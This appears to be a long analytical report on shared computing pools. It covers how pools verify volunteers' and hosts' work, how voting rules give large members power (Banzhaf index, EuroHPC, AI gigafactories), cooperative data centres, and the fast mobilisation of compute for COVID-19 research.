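AI Horde also lets volunteers lend their priority by creating a shared key, a password that gives another person the owner's place in the queue. The owner can set a spending limit and an expiry date. A volunteer with a large balance could give a key to the newspaper investigating a ministry without waiting for a committee's approval. The newspaper would get faster service, but only from models that fit on volunteers' machines, and it would have to send its documents to strangers' computers. co/core would not yet solve this confidentiality problem. Its team says the design prevents machine owners from seeing the jobs they run, but Graze's launch post warns people not to trust the network with confidential work.

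## How can a pool check that contributed work is real?

AI Horde users faked image ratings because ratings earned kudos, and any pool that gives credit for contributions creates a similar temptation. A contributor can claim hardware it does not own, invent results, or run a smaller model than it promised. The smaller model is usually the hardest of these to notice, because its answers still read well.

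### False claims in practice

io.net, a company that rents out other people's GPUs, had trouble with false hardware claims in 2024. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports the chief executive's account, in which about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect in the hope of future rewards. According to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of community notes, the team then sent heavy jobs to suspicious machines, which failed because they had no processing power. That test exposes an imaginary GPU, but a real one that is a little slower than advertised might pass.

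On Bittensor, a token network, validators score the work of other participants, called miners, and the scores determine what the miners earn. Some validators copy published scores instead of evaluating the work themselves, according to Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*. Learn Bittensor's *Weight Copying* says that copiers often earn more than honest validators and spend much less, and that the network ends up with fewer real checks. Bittensor's remedy is to encrypt new scores temporarily, so that copiers can see only old ones. This version of the remedy launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. The delay should work well when miners' performance changes quickly, but when performance is stable, old scores are nearly as useful to copiers as new ones.

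Well-known companies can also fall short of what they advertise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that hosted Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. On some hosts, the model's use of software tools was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. Users of those hosts got a worse model, though the cause may have been bugs rather than fraud.

### Running the same job twice

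BOINC, the volunteer computing software, sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to more computers, one at a time, until enough results match or it reaches a limit. According to *SETI@home* (2025), an account of that project's data processing, this duplication initially halved the effective computing power. The project later reduced the loss to a few percent by no longer duplicating most jobs on computers that had returned several correct results in a row, though it still checked them at random.

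*Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) measured how often volunteers' computers return wrong results. Of about 600 computers studied over three months, 35% returned at least one bad result, though the average error rate was only 0.2%. At that rate, two independent computers would both be wrong on about four jobs in a million. The study could not separate cheating from faulty hardware, which matters when a pool decides whom to expel. Expelling every computer that made an error would have reduced useful output by about 40%, while expelling only the worst tenth of them would have removed 70% of the errors and reduced output by less than 5%.

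Duplication cannot catch two computers that collude or share a fault. It also works badly for language models, because two computers that both run the model correctly can produce different text. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the word the model chooses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the word it rated most likely, and gave 80 different answers.

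### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

A pool can check work by comparing the model's internal calculations instead of its text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the host records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

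Checking an answer takes less compute than producing one because the model can process a finished text all at once. According to Karvonen and colleagues, checking is three to five times faster. Checking every answer would therefore add between a fifth and a third to the compute used to produce the answers, and checking one in twenty would add less than 2%.

TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially. In tests, honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such differences, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, which also covered swapped models. But it does not reliably distinguish a model running at 8-bit precision from the 16-bit original unless the host and checker have the same set-up. It also misses a host that uses a small model to write the answer and the full model only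 to make the fingerprint. Small changes to the prompt or the model's training are also hard to detect.

The newer DiFR methods fill some of these gaps. In one, the host and checker use the same random seed, which nearly determines each token the model chooses. If the host is honest, more than 98% of its tokens match the checker's, so the text serves as evidence and the host does no extra work. This method detected 4-bit compression, a common way to run a model with fewer resources, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The other method uses fingerprints and needed only two tokens to detect the same compression, but like TOPLOC it cannot prove that the full model wrote the text.

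Mixed hardware makes subtle cheating harder to detect. When honest hosts used two types of Nvidia chip, the seed method could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's output. The National Research Platform has a much wider mixture of GPUs. The checker also needs the model's weights and a machine that can run them. The weights of open models are available, but few members could run a model as large as Kimi K3.

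Someone without such a machine can only ask the service questions and judge the answers. *CertClaim* (2026), which tests services that write code, found that some earlier methods caught most substitute models but also falsely accused 50.9% to 83.3% of honest services. Its own method falsely accused 0% to 7.1% and caught every substitute in all but one setting, where it caught 80%. Even 7.1% is high for repeated use. If the errors were independent, an honest host tested monthly would have about a 59% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year.

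### Disputes, proofs and attested hardware

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) lets a weak computer settle a dispute between two powerful ones. Two providers run the same job and keep short summaries of their progress. If their results differ, a referee compares the summaries to find the first step where the providers diverged, and then the first operation within that step. The referee recalculates only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

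The referee will always accept the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If both are dishonest, it may accept a wrong answer, and if they give the same wrong answer, no dispute starts. Using two providers also doubles the computation, and both must use slower software that adds numbers in a fixed order. This software added 58% to the running time of a small Llama model on an A100 and 98% to that of a larger one, so the total computing time is roughly three to four times that of an ordinary run. The software also worked only on single GPUs, whereas the largest open models need many.

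Cryptographic proofs avoid the need for a second provider, but they take far more computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier system that took 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a normal server took to process the same text. Song's system reduces the computation by proving only a random sample of the work. With the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The main advantage of these proofs is that the host can keep its weights secret, which matters little to a pool that runs open models.

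Attested hardware relies on trust in the chip's manufacturer instead. The chip records what software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key installed at the factory. A checker verifies the signature and compares the record with the software the host promised to run. If the whole model runs inside the chip's protected area, the hardware can also hide a newspaper's documents from the machine's owner, which none of the previous checks does.

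Other designs use a small protected area to check work done on ordinary chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recalculates samples of the work in the protected area, and caught between 79.6% and 98.0% of model substitutions, depending on the settings. For most kinds of cheating, it cannot falsely accuse an honest host. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a protected Intel processor to do a full-precision run as the reference.

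Attestation cannot reveal a flaw in the manufacturer's own keys or firmware. Song also points out that it requires particular GPUs and does not cover Google's or Amazon's AI chips. It would probably exclude most of the gaming cards on volunteer networks. A pool that relied on attestation would also depend on a chip company and, indirectly, on that company's government.

### When do spot checks deter cheating?

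Most pools can afford to check only some of the work, so they need a penalty large enough to make up for the cheating they miss. Suppose a cheater gains g if nobody notices, and loses L if the pool catches it, which happens with probability p. On average, cheating brings in (1 − p)g and costs pL. Honesty therefore pays when:

pL > (1 − p)g

If p is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating on one job. A persistent cheater gets away with 19 jobs on average before getting caught, so the penalty has to exceed its expected total gain.

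For a false claim worth $50, or about 21 hours on an A100 at the price AWS's plan implied, the chance of detection has to exceed g/(g + L):

| Contributor | Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| University that could lose a $10,000 contract | $10,000 | 0.5% |
| Member with a $1,000 deposit | $1,000 | 4.8% |
| Newcomer with a $100 deposit | $100 | 33% |
| Newcomer with a free account | $0 | No probability below 100% is enough |

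A newcomer with a free account has nothing to lose by faking work. If each fake job had a 5% chance of detection, the newcomer would make an average of $950 before the pool expelled it, and could then open another account. Kondo and colleagues identified the same weakness in volunteer computing, where expulsion has little effect if people can register again under a new name.

Checks also have to fail cheaters more often than they fail honest contributors. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) calls the difference between the two failure rates the detection gap. In this model, cheaters keep their gain, such as saved electricity, even if caught. The penalty, including future earnings lost through a worse reputation, must then be at least the gain divided by the gap. If a check fails 40% of cheaters and 7% of honest contributors, the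 gap is 33 percentage points and a $50 gain requires a penalty of about $152. If the pool checks only one job in twenty, the penalty rises to about $3,030.

Qazi considers sampled computing work especially hard to police, because better imitations pass checks at a rate closer to that of real work. If a model that needs less compute passes as often as the real one, no penalty will deter its use.

A pool can help deter newcomers from faking work by holding back their first earnings. Suppose it pays $1,000 only after a newcomer has completed 20 jobs without failing a check. If each faked job has a 5% chance of being caught, someone who fakes all 20 would still be paid 36% of the time. If the chance of being caught is 20%, they would be paid only about 1% of the time, and their average reward would be about $12. The scheme would then deter faking if opening an account and faking the jobs cost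 more than that.

Pools can also concentrate their checks on the contributors they trust least. BOINC, for example, duplicates less of the work of reliable computers. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a network that checks more often as signs of cheating accumulate. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) shows that a network can check less often if cheaters stand to lose larger rewards and deposits. But a $1,000 deposit would keep out most volunteers with a spare gaming card.

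Spot checks are much better at deterring fraud than at removing rare mistakes. Kondo and colleagues calculated that a project that spot-checked 10% of its work would need more than 5,300 jobs from each computer to reduce the error rate to one in 100,000. If each job took a day, this would take 14.5 years.

### What openness costs

Identified institutions need fewer checks than anonymous contributors because they have more to lose. A university that lied about its contribution could lose its place in the consortium and hurt its chances of future grants, and the other members could sue or ask to see the machines. The National Research Platform's staff can check directly which machines are present at the sites whose hardware they manage. A consortium's checks would probably find mostly misconfigured software, which may also have been the problem at the companies that hosted Kimi K2.

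Methods of checking can differ greatly in how much computing they use. A consortium that used fingerprints to check one answer in a hundred would use less than half a percent of its computing on checks. An open network that ran every job assigned to newcomers on two of their machines would lose half of the newcomers' capacity. If newcomers supplied 30% of the network's total capacity, it would lose 15% of that total. After a rush of volunteers in a crisis, newcomers might supply 80%, and the loss would rise to 40%.

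In a political crisis, a cheater may also want something other than credit. A ministry might connect machines to the pool to corrupt a newspaper's translations, which could be worth millions of dollars to it. If the ministry valued this at $1 million and had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $19 million to deter it, and no volunteer network could impose that. For work like this, a pool would have to check every answer or use only machines whose owners it trusts.

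## How do the largest members gain control?

Checks on a member's work do not limit its influence over the pool. A university that supplies 40% of the machines may be honest about them and still decide who uses the rest. Some of this influence comes from votes, but a member's number of votes is a poor guide to how much it can decide.

### Votes and voting power

Suppose three members hold 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a decision needs more than half of the total. The largest member cannot pass anything alone, but it can block every decision because the other two have only 50 votes between them. Those two members are equally weak, even though one has 50% more votes than the other.

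The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to attack weighted voting in local government. Calculating it involves listing every combination of members that has enough votes to win and counting how often each member is decisive, meaning that the combination would lose without it.

| Winning combination | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
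| First and second | 80 | First, second |
| First and third | 70 | First, third |
| All three | 100 | First |

The first member is decisive three times and the others once each, so it has 60% of the power and they have 20% each.

Now suppose the first member gives up five votes, so the votes are 45, 35 and 20. Any two members have a majority, so nobody is decisive when all three agree. Each member is decisive in the two pairs it can form, so each has a third of the power, although the first has more than twice as many votes as the third. The first member has lost its veto and almost half its power.

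A member can even hold votes that have no effect on any result. Banzhaf's best-known example was the board of Nassau County in New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to pass anything. Any two of the three largest members could reach 58, but one of them together with all three smaller members could reach only 56. The member with 21 votes therefore never affected a result.

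### Three voting rules for one pool

The hypothetical pool that illustrated Olson's argument had one member at 40% and twelve at 5% each, figures that here represent shares of the machines. The large member's power depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Large member's power | Each small member's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote | 7 of the 13 members | 7.7% | 7.7% |
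| Votes by contribution | More than half of the votes | 83% | 1.4% |
| Double majority | More than half of the votes by contribution, and 7 of the 13 members | 31% | 5.8% |

Suppose one member supplies 40% of a pool's machines and twelve small members supply 5% each. When votes follow contributions, the large member needs only three of the small ones to pass a decision, while the small ones need eleven of the twelve to pass one without it. Under one member, one vote, seven small members who supply 35% of the machines can decide how the pool uses all of them. With a double majority, which requires a majority of both members and contributions, the large member needs six allies instead of three.

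However, a double majority does not stop the large member from blocking decisions. The small members still need eleven of their twelve votes to act without it, so it needs only two allies to block any decision. This matters if the pool is supposed to help a newspaper under pressure, because the newspaper's allocation needs approval. Suppose the ministry under investigation funds the large member and two small ones. If all three vote against the allocation, it fails, even though it would pass by ten to three under one member, one vote.

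The Banzhaf index cannot predict an alliance like that because it treats every combination of members as equally likely. It measures the opportunities a voting rule gives members to change the outcome, and members with a common funder will use those opportunities together.

### How EuroHPC divides votes and machine time

EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, uses equal votes, votes by contribution and a double majority for different decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gives the EU half of the votes on the governing board, which the European Commission casts as a single block. The participating states share the other half. The board must try to reach consensus before it votes.

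| Decision | How the states' votes count | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| General matters, such as access rules for the EU's machine time | Equally | The EU and at least half of the states |
| Plans to buy machines, and the choice of hosts | EU member states only | The EU and 55% of member states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular machine, and its sale or transfer | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |

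The EU can block any decision but cannot pass one alone. On general matters, it is decisive almost seven times as often as any one of the 29 countries that the 2021 regulation lists as unconditional members. Its share of the total power is only about 19%, because the 29 countries together have many chances to be decisive. The index makes a veto look weaker in a large group, but a member that mainly wants to block decisions would value the veto just as much.

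The 75% rule can leave a small contributor with no power, even if it holds a fifth of the votes. Suppose two states share their part of a machine's cost 60 to 40. They get 30 and 20 votes, and the EU has 50, the same weights as in the first example. The EU and the larger state have 80 votes together, enough to pass a decision, but the EU and the smaller state have only 70. The larger state now has a veto, and the smaller state's votes can never change the outcome.

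Machine time is divided more closely in proportion to funding than votes are. On the largest machines, the EU pays up to half of the costs and gets a matching share of the time. On mid-range machines, it pays at most 35% and again gets a matching share of the time, but it keeps half of the votes. The rest of the time goes to the state that hosts the machine, or to the group of states that paid for it together. Researchers in a country with no machine have to compete for the EU's share. Hosting is therefore valuable, and the 2021 regulation limits it by making a state that already hosts a large or mid-range machine wait at least five years before it can apply to host one of the next generation.

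### What private partners receive

Two industry associations belong to EuroHPC as private members. They can attend board meetings but not vote, and they choose up to half of a twelve-person group that advises on research. In return, they and their member companies are expected to contribute at least €900 million under the 2021 regulation.

According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), EuroHPC's private members had contributed €2.8 million by the end of 2024, or 0.3% of the target. Under the previous programme, they contributed about €20 million of the €420 million they had promised. The auditors attribute these shortfalls, which look like free-riding, to rules that let private members contribute only through their own unreimbursed costs on innovation projects. These projects receive about 3% of EuroHPC's research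 grants. Private members cannot invest in supercomputers or in AI factories, which combine AI-optimised supercomputers with support for the companies and researchers who use them.

Companies benefit from AI factories mainly as users. According to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the machines, EuroHPC owns them, and the host can take ownership after five years. Start-ups and small firms get computing time and technical help, but no stake in the hardware.

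For the much larger AI gigafactories, the EU has reversed this arrangement. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match it. A consortium, which can include private companies and the firms that supply the technology, pays for everything else, including all the running costs. If the EU and the states paid 17% each, the consortium would pay 66% of the equipment's capital cost.

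The public share of machine time again follows the public share of the capital cost. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect each gigafactory to have more than 100,000 AI chips. At 100,000 chips, the EU's 17% would equal full-time use of 17,000 chips, over three times the 5,000 H100s that Nagar and Eaves estimated for NAIRR. The states would have another 17,000 and the consortium 66,000. The EU would get its share without paying for the electricity, but it would be a minority user of the site.

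The consortium also manages the site. A public body, made up of the Commission and the states that contributed money, must approve a short list of decisions in advance:

- access for foreign organisations that might raise security or strategic concerns
- a major change in ownership, control or finances, or a move of critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose

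These powers would probably stop a hostile takeover, but they would not let officials choose whose job runs first on the consortium's two-thirds of the machine. A court could use the EU's share for free because it is a public body. A newspaper investigating a ministry would qualify for free time only if its work counted as a small company's innovation or it had certain kinds of EU research funding.

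A chip supplier inside the consortium has a further conflict of interest, because it helps decide what the gigafactory buys. The 2026 regulation requires "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" in such cases, but leaves the details to each site's contract.

### Influence without votes

The Commission's influence over EuroHPC goes beyond its votes. It draws up the list from which the board appoints the executive director, and the board can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it. If the post is vacant, the Commission can put one of its own officials in charge. When the EU requests computing time for an emergency, or for its security and defence, the director must grant it under conditions the board has set in advance, a right that the 2021 regulation does not give to individual states.

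The Commission can also reduce, suspend or end the EU's funding if other members fail to pay in full or on time. By the end of 2024, the states' recorded contributions had reached 5% of their target, compared with 29% for the EU. Part of the gap exists because the states' figure excludes money they paid directly to contractors. Cutting the EU's funding would also damage the Commission's own programme, so threatening to cut it is probably more useful than doing so.

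Any large member can similarly threaten to leave. In the example from Olson's theory, the small members stood to lose four times as much as the large one if it left. EuroHPC's members can withdraw on six months' notice, but EuroHPC normally owns a machine for five years or more. A large member can benefit without making the threat openly, because if the others know the pool could not replace it within six months, they will avoid proposals that might annoy it.

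Hosts have a more practical kind of control because they run the machines, open the accounts and keep the records of who used what. A host that wanted to obstruct a project could schedule maintenance when the project needed the machines or take weeks over a security review, and the board might never learn why the work was late. EuroHPC requires its hosts to have a certified audit procedure and to report each year on how users spent their computing time. This should reveal a host that systematically takes more than its share, but it is much less likely to reveal a single deliberate delay.

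These problems can be worse when a pool lacks its own engineers, because it can't check whether a host's explanation is plausible and has to believe it. The auditors found that 14 of EuroHPC's 39 additional posts were still vacant at the end of 2024, a year after it should have filled them all. They warned that this could prevent EuroHPC from carrying out its plans. The vacancies presumably also make it more dependent on the experts at its host sites.

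Because staff are limited, a change of priorities also sets back members who wanted something else. When AI factories became urgent in 2024, EuroHPC redirected its resources towards them and awarded about €765 million to seven hosts that December. It cancelled or postponed several other planned investments, and states that wanted the postponed projects had to wait. The auditors attribute the change to AI's strategic importance to EuroHPC and its participating states, so this case is not evidence that the Commission forced the change through.

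Donors of cloud credits can gain control without a vote or a seat on the board. Credits are a promise of access to machines that the donor still owns, usually with an expiry date and only on the donor's own service. A credit spent on a machine that would otherwise be idle also costs the donor much less than its face value. Researchers who use the credits build their projects with the donor's tools and have to redo some of the work if they switch providers. NAIRR's corporate donors also have seats on its matching committee.

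None of this requires bad intentions, and cloud credits have helped many researchers who had no alternative. The danger depends on how much of a pool's capacity comes from one donor. A pool can easily absorb the loss of a donor that supplies 5%, but if a company supplies half, the pool would hesitate to host a newspaper's investigation of that company.

### The German banks' data centre

Equal votes may not solve this problem, because a cooperative's members can give them up. GAD eG ran data centres for German cooperative banks from 1963 to 2015. RESET's *A Future Vision of Data Centres* describes it as the first cooperative data processing centre. Serving banks was a demanding test of the cooperative model, because banks need systems that rarely fail and regulators inspect how they handle data.

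GAD increased its revenue and number of sites, partly by acquiring other organisations, according to Platform.coop's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*. It then merged with Fiducia IT AG, which did similar work for cooperative banks elsewhere in Germany, and ceased to exist as a cooperative in 2015. The merged business was a joint-stock company, where shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares. This was a mild form of demutualisation, since cooperative banks remained the main owners of the company, now called Atruvia.

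Merk (2026), in *Cooperative Data Centers*, uses GAD to explain why data-centre cooperatives succeed and why they are fragile. They can emerge when members save money, share risks, gain legal or financial advantages, and trust the surrounding cooperative culture. Rising costs and a consolidating market then push them towards demutualisation. Merk concludes that cooperative AI infrastructure can work only with stable finance, concrete benefits and governance that can cope with growth.

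Bank mergers may have contributed. They account for most of the fall in the number of German cooperative banks, from about 7,000 in 1970 to about 1,000 by 2015. A bank that has absorbed six others has seven times the computing bill but, under one member, one vote, only one of the seven votes the banks had between them. It has an obvious reason to prefer a company that gives more votes to members who put in more money.

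GAD's 52 years still compare well with most technology companies. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offers a likely reason in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). He argues that the best owners of a firm are those who can own it at the lowest total cost, counting both the cost of running it together and the cost of dealing with it as outsiders. Customers gain from ownership if a supplier could otherwise exploit them, but making decisions together becomes expensive when they want different things. Member ownership therefore works best when members have similar interests. Investors have an advantage because nearly all of them want a return on their money.

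GAD's members were unusually alike. They were in the same business, had the same regulators and needed much the same software. They mostly served separate local areas, so they had few trade secrets to keep from each other. A pool that served physicists, start-ups, courts and newspapers would have none of these advantages. The physicists would want a few very large training runs, while the newspapers would want a model that answers within seconds.

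Metering each member's compute use leaves fewer decisions for the largest members to control. Members do not need to agree on how each uses its own hours, and they can settle most arguments about who is owed what with an accounting rule. They still have to agree on which machines to buy, how much capacity to hold in reserve and whose work to interrupt in an emergency, so any check on the largest members' power has to cover these decisions.

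A diverse membership makes a pool harder to govern, but some of that diversity also makes the pool harder to capture. A pool that admitted only newspapers would probably be easier to run. However, its members would all need the machines in the same week, when a big story broke, and a government that wanted to intimidate them could put pressure on all of them in the same way.

### Votes in multinational proposals

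Proposals for countries to develop AI together face the same tension. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", pool chips, researchers and data to train models close to the frontier. Members would contribute what they could, and their access and licensing rights would depend on how much they contributed. Governments would oversee the project, but its appointed leaders would be free to run it, so that long negotiations did not stall it.

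This November 2025 proposal leaves the voting rule to the founding members. Its main model for contributions is CERN, where richer countries pay more but every member state has one vote. The partnership could adopt CERN's contribution rule with or without its voting rule. One country might supply 40% of the resources and twelve others 5% each. If votes followed contributions, the large country would have 83% of the power, as calculated above, compared with less than 8% if each country had one vote.

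By contrast, the Council of the European Union's January 2026 rules for gigafactories specify the votes in detail. They allow a gigafactory to have sites in several countries. To select a consortium, the EuroHPC board needs the EU's consent as well as the double majority of member states and population. Decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body need 75% of the votes. The EU holds half of these votes, even though it pays at most 17% of the equipment's cost, and the states vote in proportion to what they paid for that site. A junior partner in a two-country gigafactory could therefore have no power, like the state with 20 votes.

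Abecassis and colleagues argue that a multinational project is less likely than a single country to withhold its models, because members with different strategic interests would resist. This is plausible if cutting off access requires broad agreement, but if granting access does, the same differences would make withholding easier, because any member with a veto could refuse. The proposal also calls for quick decisions from a diverse group, which Hansmann's theory suggests would be difficult. Delegating power to appointed leaders would speed up decisions, but the largest member would then care a great deal about who appoints them.

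Members have less to lose from being outvoted if they share only part of the work. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the proposal on the OECD's AI website, suggests that countries share the cost of training and then run the finished model separately. A member that already had the weights could lose every later vote and still keep its current model, and it would need the others again only to train the next one.

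### How much control should a large contributor have?

The case for giving large contributors some control is strong. A member is unlikely to spend a billion euros on machines if twelve smaller members can outvote it and redirect them the following year. A pool that insisted on equal votes might therefore stay too small to be much of a check on anyone's power.

The example of EuroHPC's private members seems to support this argument, since they have no votes and contributed almost nothing. But the auditors say the rules gave them few ways to contribute, so giving them votes might have made little difference. The gigafactories will be a better test, because private partners there provide most of the money and get operational control and most of the machine time in return.

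Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that Abecassis and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows that control can be temporary. Its American member, Comsat, began in 1964 with 61% of the votes, when the United States had most of the relevant technology. Other countries joined anyway because they wanted the service. As their use grew, they negotiated new rules, which took effect in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the board's votes. A compute pool could write such a reduction into its founding agreement so that small members would not have to negotiate it later.

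A large contributor can reasonably expect to protect what it paid for through a guaranteed share of machine time and a say in the budget, but it does not need to control what other members do with their shares. EuroHPC's division of machine time gives this protection without any votes, because the EU keeps its share of a machine even if the host state disapproves of the EU's users.

**Vote caps** are the simplest safeguard against a dominant member. If the thirteen-member pool limited the large member to a fifth of all votes, its Banzhaf power would fall from 83% to 24%. German law lets cooperatives of businesses give a large member extra votes, but only up to a tenth of the votes present at a meeting. Cooperatives whose members are mostly other cooperatives, as GAD's were, can depart from this rule. A large member can easily evade a cap by paying the costs of several small members and expecting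 their support. A cap also gives members less reason to contribute beyond the level at which their votes stop growing, and it has no effect on a large member's threat to leave.

Reserved capacity is harder to evade, since it limits what a majority can take. EuroHPC already protects the EU this way, because new partners who join a host's consortium cannot reduce the EU's share of machine time. A pool could give its small members the same guarantee and require a double majority to change it. It could protect an emergency reserve similarly. The large member's ability to block would help the newspaper if the founding rules opened the reserve automatically and required a vote to close it. But the members would have to agree on what opens the reserve before they know whom it will help.

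Exit rules can weaken the threat to leave, but they should not trap anybody. Departing EuroHPC members remain liable for commitments made before they gave notice. Countries that have left but helped to pay for the machines of an earlier EuroHPC programme keep their votes on decisions about those machines. For a compute pool, the most useful rule would be joint ownership of the hardware. A departing member could receive its share of the machines' remaining value in money, and the chips would stay with the pool.

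However, the chips might still be in the departing member's building, and a government could give that member orders. To limit these risks, the pool could cap how much capacity any one member hosts. If no member hosted more than a fifth, the pool would keep at least 80% of its capacity when one left. It would also have to spread its chips over at least five sites, which is fine for running many copies of a finished model but makes training a large one slower and harder.

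## How quickly have compute pools been mobilised before?

Good rules about votes and exits are little use in an emergency if a pool takes months to provide any machines, as it would under ordinary merit review. In March 2020, when scientists suddenly wanted supercomputers for COVID-19 research, three very different pools provided computing power much faster. The US government and IBM organised one, a European association of computing centres ran another, and the third was Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their own computers.

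### Two weeks in March

The American pool was the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe how they and others set it up in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. Government agencies and cloud companies had already begun to offer computing for pandemic research, but each ran its own scheme.

| Date in March 2020 | What happened |
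|---|---|
| 11–12 | IBM and supercomputing specialists start to discuss a joint effort |
| 14–15 | IBM takes the idea to the Department of Energy's laboratories |
| 17 | Dario Gil, IBM's research director, approaches the White House science office, which assigns an official to help create the consortium |
| 19 | The organisers recruit the head of XSEDE, an NSF programme whose application system handles nearly 2,000 requests for computing a year |
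| 22 | The application system is ready, and the president announces the consortium |
| 23 | The website opens |
| 24 | The first proposal arrives |
| 26 | The first project starts |

The announcement came 11 days after the first conversations and only five days after the approach to the White House. The organisers saved time by doing without contracts. Members agreed to a simple statement of intent to provide computing and expertise free of charge and at their own risk, with no liability to each other and no attempt to influence or restrict one another.

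At launch, the COVID-19 HPC Consortium had 16 systems with a combined power of more than 330 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020). CIO Dive puts the number of GPUs at 34,000. The pool's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists one machine, Summit at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory, at 200 petaflops, or about 60% of the total computing power at launch.

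### From proposal to machine

Paul Dabbar, then an under secretary at the Department of Energy, described the consortium's three main committees to DCD, a magazine about data centres. He and Gil chaired the executive committee, which dealt with governance. A science committee generally reviewed proposals in about three days, compared with about three months for a typical grant process. An allocation committee then chose a machine for each successful project.

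The science committee used much the same criteria as NAIRR, whose process draws on the consortium's. But it considered how much a project might help the pandemic response instead of whether it fitted a focus area. The allocation committee, like NAIRR's matching committee, consisted of people from the organisations that supplied the machines. Researchers could ask for a machine they already knew.

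Successful applicants still had to complete the host's usual procedure for new users, which was the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. The organisers expected the procedure to be slow, but the hosts prioritised it and it typically took a day or two.

Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reports that a University of Utah team applied on the last Sunday in March and had approval by Tuesday. Its leader, Thomas Cheatham, had used large allocations on NSF's machines for some time, and said the consortium helped mainly by providing immediate access. Teams like his were presumably the easiest to serve, since they already knew how to use the machines.

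Adding new donors took longer than adding new users. Dell started the process in April and took about a month to join. American officials began talking to Japan about the supercomputer Fugaku in mid-April, but it joined only at the end of June, the month it became the world's fastest.

### Demand came early

By then, applications had slowed. The Department of Energy counted 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May, but the next 50 or so took until July. The table's April figures for projects and machines come from Nextgov's *White House Expands Coronavirus-Focused Supercomputing Consortium* (2020).

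| When | Proposals | Projects | Size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 2020 | 1 by 24 March | 1 by 26 March | 16 systems, over 330 petaflops |
| April 2020 | 50 by 15 April | At least 15 matched to machines | 30 supercomputers, over 400 petaflops |
| 1 July 2020 | More than 148 | 78 approved, 68 of them running | Over 40 providers, at least 485 petaflops |
| Close, May 2022 | More than 200 | 114 in total | 42 members, 603 petaflops |

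Roughly three-quarters of all proposals to the COVID-19 HPC Consortium arrived in the first 100 days. In November 2020, the consortium began looking for projects that could have an effect within six months (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months*, 2020). It stopped accepting requests on 1 May 2022.

The petaflops in the table measure what members listed, which may differ greatly from what researchers used. Brase and colleagues regret that there was no time to connect the machines to a common accounting system, which would have shown how much computing each project used. Bronson Messer, Oak Ridge's director of science, gave a rough idea in summer 2020, when he told DCD that COVID-19 projects had received "hundreds of thousands of node hours" on Summit since the start of February. Summit has 4,608 nodes, so even a million node-hours would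 be about nine days of the whole machine. If Messer's phrase was accurate, pandemic research had taken less than about 5% of Summit's time.

### Europe's fast track

The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) brings together Europe's five largest supercomputing centres and involves 26 countries. López, Del Debbio and colleagues (2021) report in *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* that a small committee started work on a fast-track call on 21 March 2020, a day before the American announcement. The first requests arrived a couple of days later.

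PRACE normally takes five months to respond to a proposal. Under its COVID-19 fast track, reviewers finished in a few days and the computing centres then arranged machine time in about a week. The University of Manchester's 2020 notice, *PRACE COVID-19 Project Call*, told applicants to expect an evaluation within a week.

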